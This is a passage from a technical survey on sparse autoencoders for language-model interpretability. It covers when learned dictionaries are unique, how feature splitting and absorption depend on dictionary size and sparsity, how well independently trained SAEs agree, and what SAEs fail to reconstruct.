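An SAE can learn the wrong atoms if $k$ is too small. Suppose the true atoms are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the activations $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common. An SAE with two latents, no offset and $k = 2$ can reconstruct every activation with the true atoms. With $k = 1$, one latent has to reconstruct $(1,1)$ as well as its own feature, and the error is lowest when its atom tilts 32 degrees towards the other. With three latents and $k = 1$, the SAE can again reconstruct everything, but only with the composite $(0.71, 0.71)$ as its third atom.

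In both cases the learned atoms overlap although the true ones are perpendicular. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier work found such overlap when $k$ is wrong and suggested choosing the $k$ that makes the atoms closest to perpendicular. This is only a heuristic, because the true atoms may also overlap.

### Smaller dictionaries need twice as many active atoms

Peng and colleagues take the opposite position to Leask and colleagues: models do have atomic features, and the differences between SAEs arise because the SAEs are too small or too sparse. They assume that a true dictionary of $M$ atoms reproduces every activation exactly, with at most $K$ non-negative coefficients. Unlike Hillar and Sommer, they allow rivals of other sizes. For 4,096 true atoms with 40 active, their theorem gives the first three rows of this table:

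| Atoms in the rival | Active atoms allowed | Can it reproduce every activation? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 40 | Only if it is the true dictionary |
| Any number | Fewer than 40 | No |
| Fewer than 4,096 | 40 to 79 | No |
| Fewer than 4,096 | 80 or more | Possibly |
| More than 4,096 | 40 | Only if it is the true dictionary plus unused atoms |
| 4,096 or more | More than 40 | Possibly |

The fifth row is not part of the theorem, but it follows from intersecting the spans of supports, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

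The example of three atoms in the plane shows why the limit is $2K$. Let the atoms be $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$, with one active at a time, so $K=1$. The middle atom is a combination of the other two, so we can drop it, but activations that used it then need two active atoms instead of one.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any 40 true atoms. Their activations vary so much that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. The rival has finitely many supports, so one of these supports must span the same space or a larger one. The rival therefore needs at least 40 active atoms.
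2. Each true atom now has a code in the rival dictionary. Link the atom to the rival atoms in that code. Any 40 true atoms together have links to at most as many rival atoms as one rival support contains. Any group of up to 80 true atoms has links to at least as many rival atoms as the group has members, because the true atoms in it are independent.
3. If the rival uses at most 79 atoms at a time, these two facts make it possible to pair every true atom with a different rival atom. Peng and colleagues prove this with a new version of Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result on pairing. The rival therefore has at least 4,096 atoms.

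A second theorem gives a stronger lower bound for almost every choice of atoms. An alternative dictionary with $M'$ atoms must use at least $1 + (n-1)(M-M')/M$ of them at a time. In 768 dimensions, reducing the dictionary from 4,096 atoms to 3,072 raises the number of active atoms from 40 to at least 193.

The theorem's richness assumption requires activations from all $3 \times 10^{96}$ supports, and infinitely many from each, because any finite set of code vectors lies on finitely many lines. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so strictly its activations are never rich. A dictionary with one atom for every possible input would reproduce them all with a single active atom. The theorem excludes this kind of dictionary, which does best in Dorrell's limit, only because it assumes infinitely many distinct activations.

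### What an undersized dictionary recovers

A real SAE has some error and probably fewer latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ atoms and up to $K$ active, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it contains a close copy of every atom with

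$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. The corresponding latent also fires on nearly the same inputs as the true feature. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the common features, while keeping those it already had.

The theorem has three main premises. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other. Not every support needs to occur, but within each one that does, the coefficients must vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. Both dictionaries must also satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, $\|Dv\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

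The proof starts from the dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common atoms, whose error is at most $K\,T(m)$. Any near-optimal dictionary therefore has low error on most supports that contain a common atom. Peng and colleagues replace Hillar and Sommer's pigeonhole argument with restricted isometry. Nearby activations must have similar codes, so one learned support works for a whole region. Intersecting these learned supports then isolates the atom.

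If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, four times as many latents guarantee twice as many atoms. If $\alpha$ is 1, as it roughly is for word frequencies, the guaranteed number barely grows until $m$ is close to $M$. At $K = 40$ the proof needs the constant $C$ to be above $10^{100}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE of practical size that is missing any appreciable number of features. Peng and colleagues report that simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than the bound suggests.

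Nested features violate the first premise because the child never occurs without its parent, as a Labrador never occurs without a dog. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the result for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has one latent that fires on nearly the same inputs as the parent, and one for each child.

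They use this to explain why parents disappear in medium-sized SAEs. Take again the case in which every dog is a Labrador or a poodle:

- With one latent for the family, the SAE learns mostly the dog direction, with a little of each breed, and the latent fires on every dog.
- With two latents, it learns "dog plus Labrador" and "dog plus poodle", and no latent fires on every dog.
- With three latents, it can learn the parent and both children, so the dog latent returns.

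The last step requires that the SAE allow two active latents per family and that the ratio between the parent's and the child's coefficients vary. If the ratio were constant, two latents would already reconstruct every dog example exactly, and a third would add nothing.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts for each model, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised $k$ with size, from 32 for the smallest SAEs to 128 for the two largest.

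**Agreement across sizes.** Two latents match if their atoms have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent can match at most one latent in any other SAE. A latent is persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE. The table gives the share of persistent latents, first with the original $k$ and then after Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller SAE with $k = 128$.

| Latents | Gemini, original $k$ | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron, original $k$ | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
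|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The headline figure of about 70% is for SAEs with 4,096 latents, which gave the best result of these three sizes. For comparison, when two Gemini SAEs of that size differed only in their random seed, 87% of the latents matched. In the larger SAEs, common latents were much more likely to be persistent than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

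With 16,384 latents, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave a median of 1% and at most 15%. Most of these comparisons are between collections that share some text, because one collection contains all the others and only two pairs, such as Wikipedia-based and other text, have no datasets in common.

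Peng and colleagues also used categories with known hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent that identified it best on half of the data and scored that latent on the other half. The average score at every level was highest with a dictionary of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The table shows, for each prefix, the share of words on which the latent for "words starting with a" fired.

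| Latents | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and their atoms contained part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, the SAE had both the parent latent and its children. The median cosine similarity of the prefix latents' atoms also fell, from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072.

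But $k$ increased with the number of latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the larger $k$, the dip in the parent's score disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too small a $k$. If so, the parent's return is better evidence for an effect of $k$ than of dictionary size.

The same interpretation fits the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues. Their average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 while the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304, so the larger SAEs may have learned latents that combine several features because too few latents were active to represent each feature separately.

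The two kinds of test give better results at different values of $k$, though. A larger $k$ brought the parents back in small SAEs but lowered the share of persistent latents in five of the six comparisons above. If one true $K$ applied to all sizes, we would expect the SAEs that use it to do better on both kinds of test.

### What a match at 0.7 means

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If the dog and Labrador directions are perpendicular, the absorbed atom $(d_p + d_c)/\sqrt2$ has a similarity of 0.707 with the dog atom, just above the 0.7 needed for a match. A larger SAE could therefore lose its dog latent to absorption, and the latent would still count as persistent under the test.

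*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents of one SAE that would pass this test but respond to different things. One fires on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose", and their atoms have a similarity of 0.74. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either atom to the activations had nearly the same effect on the model's output, so the SAE had probably split one direction between two latents according to context. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, and it means that an SAE can have more latents than the model uses directions. Of the pairs of aligned atoms they analysed, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions.

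Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activations. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs were persistent, so most of the agreement does not depend on comparing atoms. Some of the remaining agreement may come from pairs like these.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models in general. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text and learns to place related texts close together, whereas Leask and colleagues studied GPT-2's activations at each token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next. Peng and colleagues' SAEs for the two models shared only about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) at a correlation of 0.7, although the models processed the same texts.

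### Two objectives, two answers

Dorrell proves that at an L1 optimum, if one latent fires only when another does, their atoms are identical. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary has pairs of latents with different atoms where one fires only when the other does. Both results can hold because the two objectives penalize active atoms differently.

With an L1 penalty, merging the dog and Labrador directions reduces the penalty term whenever both are active. A TopK SAE has no penalty for using two atoms instead of one, as long as the code stays within the limit of $k$ active atoms. Merging then helps only if the freed place is needed for something else, as it is when $k$ is too small. Peng and colleagues set $k$ equal to the true $K$, which leaves a place for every active feature.

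The results also concern different properties of a latent. For nested features, Peng and colleagues' guarantee covers when each latent fires but not its atom. As the previous section showed, adding a multiple of the parent's atom to the child's can leave the firing patterns unchanged, so two SAEs could satisfy the theorem with different Labrador atoms. The L1 penalty selects one dictionary from this family. If the child can be much stronger than the parent, as Peng and colleagues assume, the selected dictionary is almost the true one, because the parent's latent has to be inactive only on the few activations where the parent is weakest relative to the child.

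Neither result shows that splitting stops once an SAE has as many latents as the model has features. In Peng and colleagues' theory, restricted isometry keeps the cosine similarity of any two unit-length atoms at or below $1 - \gamma^2$, which rules out the crowded dictionaries of Dorrell's limit. SAE training does not enforce this bound. SAEs also never reconstruct real activations perfectly, and a TopK SAE with spare latents can reduce the error by using them for composites of features it has already found.

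## Whether independently trained dictionaries agree

If activations have one correct dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs of the same size must end with the same atoms and codes, whatever random weights they start from. Researchers can check this on a real model without knowing its true features, usually by training several SAEs that differ only in the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

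### Pairing latents and scoring the pairs

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so a comparison has to pair them first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity between atoms. Researchers then score the pairs with one of three measures:

- **Mean matched similarity** is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i |\langle d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|$ for unit-length atoms.
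- **The share of matched latents** is the fraction of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.
- **Support overlap** compares the codes of one activation. It is the number of latents active in both SAEs, after pairing, divided by the number active in either. For two supports of 40 latents, an overlap of 0.4 means that about 23 are the same.

The mean similarity and the share of pairs above a similarity threshold can give very different impressions of the same SAEs. For example, with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, if half of the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.6, the mean is 0.8 and the share is 50%. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the mean is the same but the share is 100%.

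Scores also depend on the dimension. Two unrelated dictionaries of 16,000 random atoms would have a mean score of only about 0.15 in 768 dimensions, while unrelated dictionaries of 16 atoms in eight dimensions would have a mean score of very roughly 0.6.

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing atoms both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

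The similarities between paired latents formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, so most of the unmatched latents were not near misses. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The curve they fitted to these results levels off above zero, so they expect some latents to remain unmatched however many SAEs they add.

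Many unmatched latents still had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a description of this latent predicted when it would fire with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another SAE of the same design finds.

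Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They reported a mean matched similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same language model and argued that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard test. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from Pythia-160M | Output of the sixth feedforward layer | Residual stream at layer 8 |
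| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Hyperparameters | Fixed, then varied one at a time | Chosen for the highest agreement |
| Measure | Share of latents above 0.7 | Mean similarity of atoms |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

The choice of measure explains part of the difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The mean similarity of the paired atoms was 0.454, but only 2.2% of the latents passed the test Paulo and Belrose used.

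The SAEs of Song and colleagues still seem to have been more stable. About 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, whereas more than half of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's experiment had no good match. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of latents grows, which favours the smaller SAE of Song and colleagues. But agreement rises with training time, which should have favoured Paulo and Belrose's SAE. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

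The two groups disagree about whether L1 or TopK SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK on GPT-2, at matched sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia, where their L1 SAE had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered its average agreement. The models and training methods also differed, so neither result settles the question in general.

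Song and colleagues explain the stability of TopK SAEs using Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. They assume that the encoder returns exactly $z$ when it receives $Dz$, for every code $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries, which would mean that two different sparse codes never produce the same activation. But O'Neill and colleagues' result on the amortisation gap rules out such an encoder for an overcomplete dictionary when two or more atoms can be active, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't explain the score of 0.80.

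### Rare latents and shared subspaces

Both groups found that common latents agree more than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most common latents. Most latents were at around 0.84. Similar atoms usually had similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

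Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions across several models and SAE designs. Removing an unstable latent had little effect. The unstable latents mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they occupied nearly the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run.

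Suppose one run learns the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another learns $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The runs share no atoms, but both pairs span the same plane, so with signed coefficients either pair reconstructs every activation in that plane exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret much of the dependence on seeds as this kind of ambiguity rather than noise. For these latents, the activations would determine a subspace but not the atoms within it.

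Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that two SAEs agree. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, however, only 29% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents and 47% of a ReLU SAE's latents matched the reference.

### A stable dictionary with undetermined codes

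All of the scores above concern atoms. The definition of identifiability by Nelson and colleagues, which the first section described, also requires the codes to agree. For two SAEs with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$, there must be a signed permutation matrix $\Pi$, which reorders the latents and may flip their signs, such that

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D .$$

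They call this statistical identifiability.

Their impossibility theorem shows that the second inequality doesn't imply the first. For $k = 2$, take these four atoms in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.894, 0.447), \quad d_4 = (0.447, 0.894).$$

The activation $(1, 1)$ equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $0.745\,(d_3 + d_4)$. If coefficients can be negative, either pair can represent every activation in the plane. One encoder could always use the first pair and another always the second. Both would be continuous and reconstruct equally well with the same dictionary, but they would activate different latents for every nonzero activation.

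The general construction places all the atoms in a $k$-dimensional subspace, so the spark is far too low for unique codes. A dictionary trained on real activations won't have this structure. The theorem shows that agreement between dictionaries doesn't guarantee agreement between codes, but it doesn't show how often codes disagree in practice.

### Near-identifiability on the supports that occur

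Classical theory's remedy is restricted isometry, which nobody can check efficiently for all sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues require it only on sets of atoms that two codes are likely to use between them. Let $S$ be the union of the supports of two randomly drawn codes. The dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property at level $\delta$ if, for almost every such $S$, it multiplies the squared length of every vector that is nonzero only on $S$ by a factor between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. This is similar to Garfinkle and Hillar's condition, but quantitative. Theirs requires only that the atoms in the union of any two supports that occur be linearly independent.

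To estimate how close an SAE comes, Nelson and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in $S$. These would all be 1 if the atoms were perpendicular. Their measure is the average squared distance from 1:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}(\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j}\langle d_i, d_j\rangle^2 .$$

For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average squared deviation of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues from 1 should be about $79/768 \approx 0.10$. For a plain TopK SAE on Pythia-160M it was 0.183, so atoms that tend to be active together overlap more than random ones do. This average can be small even when $\delta$ is large, because $\delta$ depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1. For random atoms, $\delta$ is around 0.75.

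Their second theorem says that two SAEs nearly agree, in both atoms and codes, if they meet these conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation to within $\epsilon$, and both satisfy the approximate property at level $\delta$.
- For each latent, some two supports have that latent and no other in common, and any two latents sometimes appear in disjoint supports.
- Within each support, the coefficients fill a region with positive volume.

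The proof adapts the pigeonhole argument from the section on unique dictionaries, using volume instead of counting. The codes on one support of the first SAE fill a 40-dimensional region, and some support of the second SAE must cover a part of it with positive volume. That part contains 40 linearly independent codes, so the atoms in the two supports span nearly the same space. Intersecting such spaces isolates the matching atoms, as before.

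For the matching atoms, the theorem gives

$$\|d_i \mp d'_{\pi(i)}\| \le 2\rho, \qquad \rho = \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

provided that $\rho$ is at most $\tfrac14\sqrt{1-\delta}$. The number $\zeta$ is larger when the codes on a support are further from linear dependence. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, so do the bounds on the atoms and codes.

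In the running example, this condition requires the error $\epsilon$ to be below 0.0066 even if $\delta = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$, which is about the largest $\zeta$ that unit-length activations allow. The TopK SAE on Pythia has a typical error of 0.41, about 60 times as large. The proof guarantees a much smaller $\zeta$, below $10^{-3900}$, because it allows the second SAE to divide each region among all $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible supports.

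The condition on coefficients replaces an earlier assumption that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the problem after the paper was accepted, when they translated the argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The original assumption ensured 40 independent codes on each support, but not that those codes shared a support in the second SAE. The Lean proof now checks the main argument and the bounds, but not the step that derives $\zeta$ from the new assumption.

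### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps, each aimed at one obstacle to agreement.

An ordinary TopK SAE can't use negative coefficients, so it needs two opposite atoms to represent a direction along which activations can be positive or negative. AbsTopK needs only one, because it keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their signs.

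Nelson and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that estimates $\mathcal{R}(S)$ for each activation, where $S$ is the set of 80 latents that respond most strongly. The penalty discourages overlap between atoms that could explain the same activation. They call the resulting model an identifiable SAE, or iSAE.

**An encoder with several steps.** The single-pass encoder can't compute exact sparse codes, so they replaced it with five rounds of

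$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(Sz^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big),$$

where $S$ is now a learned matrix and $z^{(0)} = 0$. If $W = D^\top$ and $S = I - D^\top D$, each round adds to the code the inner products between the atoms and whatever the current code fails to reconstruct, then keeps the 40 strongest entries. This allows later rounds to correct errors caused by overlapping atoms.

They tested the changes on noiseless artificial activations, each combining 40 of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The table gives mean matched similarity, followed by support overlap, for SAEs trained from different seeds. Each row adds one change to the row above.

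| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| Signed latents | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| Several encoder steps | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

On the artificial data, the full variant is almost perfectly stable, with a mean squared error of 0.001. No algorithm with proven guarantees covers the case of 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, but this SAE worked in that setting with about 80 million samples. When the true atoms came in clusters, the similarity was still 0.932 and the overlap 0.873.

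The second row shows that encoders can cause SAEs to disagree. Two SAEs with signed latents had nearly the same atoms, but their supports overlapped by only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and ran orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914.

The artificial data give the new design an advantage over plain TopK. Their coefficients are positive or negative with equal probability, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents to represent all 4,096 directions with both signs, but it has only 4,096.

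On Pythia-160M, the full variant had the lowest error but agreed slightly less across seeds than plain TopK. Signed latents alone gave the most agreement, with about 31 of 40 active latents in common instead of 23, but raised the error slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177. The overlap penalty reduced $\mathcal{R}$ from 0.183 to 0.114. It made the codes from orthogonal matching pursuit more consistent, but not those from the SAE's own encoder.

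Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from optimisation, but they add that the SAEs may be too small. The reconstruction errors suggest that the data matter too. With the same number of atoms and the same $k$, the full variant reproduced the artificial activations almost exactly but left about a seventh of the squared length of the real ones unexplained.

### Agreement without truth

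Disagreement between runs is evidence against the training procedure, not against the uniqueness of the dictionary. On the artificial data, every SAE was trained on activations from the same known atoms, but agreement between runs was only 0.606 for TopK, compared with 0.999 for the full variant.

Independently trained dictionaries can disagree even when they contain close matches to the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The atoms that best matched the true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. The agreement score was lower because it includes the spare latents, which differed between runs, while the comparison with the true features leaves them out.

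Agreement between runs doesn't show that the learned atoms are the true ones. Take the two independent sources from the section on independent components, with the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. With enough data, every run of principal component analysis returns the same perpendicular directions of greatest variance, $(0.894, 0.447)$ and $(-0.447, 0.894)$. The first lies exactly halfway between the true atoms, with a similarity of 0.894 to each, and the second has a similarity of only 0.447 to each. Every run has this error because the method assumes that the atoms are perpendicular.

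In their simulations, Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs tracked similarity to the true atoms and was a practical lower bound on it. In this example, the agreement is 1 and the average similarity to the true atoms is 0.67, so the bound doesn't hold in general.

Independently trained SAEs can agree because they share biases, such as the L1 penalty's bias toward absorbed dictionaries. Extra constraints can also raise agreement, as in archetypal SAEs (covered in a later section), but then the atoms can be trusted only as far as the constraint can.

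Shared starting weights are another source of agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains much of the similarity other researchers found between SAEs for neighbouring layers. Ghosh and colleagues may also have compared SAEs with the same starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

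An extreme case is a baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an SAE whose atoms are random and never updated, so that training changes only the encoder and the offsets. Two such SAEs with the same seed would have a matched similarity of exactly 1, although training never changed their atoms. The usual quality scores might not reveal this. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen or restricted random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

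## How far real activations meet the conditions

Comparing SAEs with one another tests the training procedure more than the activations. The uniqueness theorems require each activation to be a sum of a few features, with little error. Each feature must have a single direction, the directions must not overlap too much, and the features must occur in enough combinations. Researchers have measured something about each of these conditions in real networks, but nearly all the measurements use SAEs, so they describe learned latents and only indirectly the true features.

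### The part that SAEs leave out

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 latents per dimension and an average of 160 active latents, compared with 40 in the running example. The SAEs explained 85.2% of the variance of the activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 88.7% at layer 19, and 80.5% at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The typical error is therefore 0.34 to 0.44 times as long as the activation, when the activation is measured from the average. In the running example, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allowed at most 0.019, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem allowed at most 0.0066.

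In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error follows a power law in the number of latents, plus a constant. This suggests that some error would remain however many latents were added.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether this remainder has structure. They used a linear map to predict the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the activations. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Some of this is unavoidable, because the activation contains the error. If the error were independent noise that made up 15% of the activation's variance in every direction, a linear map would predict 15% of the error's variance.

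The error's squared length is more informative. A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of its variation, but would predict 0% if the error were independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. Such noise is equally likely to be $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, which have the same length, so its squared length is uncorrelated with every entry of $x$. The ICA theorems tolerate any amount of independent Gaussian noise, but SAE errors are not noise of this kind.

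Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that the linear map predicts and a nonlinear remainder. Features that the SAE has not yet learned should mostly fall in the linear part, since a linear readout can estimate their coefficients. In the middle layers they studied most closely, widening the SAEs at a fixed sparsity reduced the total error but left the nonlinear part about constant. The amortisation gap explains little of the error. When they kept the atoms but replaced the encoder with a greedy search for each code, the unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

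The results in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fit this account. SAEs trained only on clinical text reconstructed Gemma-2-9b activations with less error than general-purpose SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of the error that remained. With fewer features to cover, the specialised SAEs could represent a larger share of them.

The nonlinear part also contains some structure. A new SAE trained on it explained 41% of its variance, compared with 46% for an SAE trained on the linear part. The latents of the SAE trained on the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are too small to show that the two parts differ in kind.

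One result seems to favour linear features. A linear function of $x$ predicts $\|x\|^2$ almost perfectly, which Engels and colleagues find reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular and feature $i$ has about the same coefficient $c_i$ whenever it is active, then

$$\|x\|^2 \approx \sum_i z_i^2 = \sum_i c_i z_i ,$$

which is linear in the coefficients. But activations without any sparse structure can pass the same test. Write $x = \mu + v$, where $\mu$ is the average activation. Then $\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + 2\mu^\top v + \|v\|^2$, and if $\mu$ is long compared with $v$, the linear term dominates whatever the structure of $v$.

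### Latents that fire on much of the text

In the running example, the average feature is active on about 1% of inputs, but some SAE latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents were an accident of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. When they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again.

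So dense latents reflect something in the activations, but not necessarily dense features. Many sparse features sharing a small subspace would produce the same result, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of such features. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the explained latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, near the output, promote words that begin with a certain letter or affect the certainty of the model's next-word prediction.

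Their counts imply that the layer-25 SAE has about 105 dense latents, each firing on more than a tenth of the tokens, so more than ten are active on the average token. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing latents of an SAE account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

A few dense features don't prevent codes from being unique, since spark limits only the total number of active atoms. They are a greater problem for identifying the atoms. A feature that is active on every token is in effect the parent of every other feature, so sparsity can't determine how much of its direction each other atom contains. If several features are always active, any other basis of the subspace they span gives equally sparse codes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the true directions without lining up with them. ICA could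 separate such features without sparsity, but only if they were independent. Distance from the start of a sentence, for example, is clearly related to capital letters and grammar.

Some dense latents also lack a fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Even if a theorem guaranteed exact recovery of such a direction, the direction would still not correspond to one concept.

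### Features that need more than one direction

An atom and its coefficient describe a quantity that varies along a line, but some representations have other shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, including one for the days of the week. In small recurrent networks, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains.

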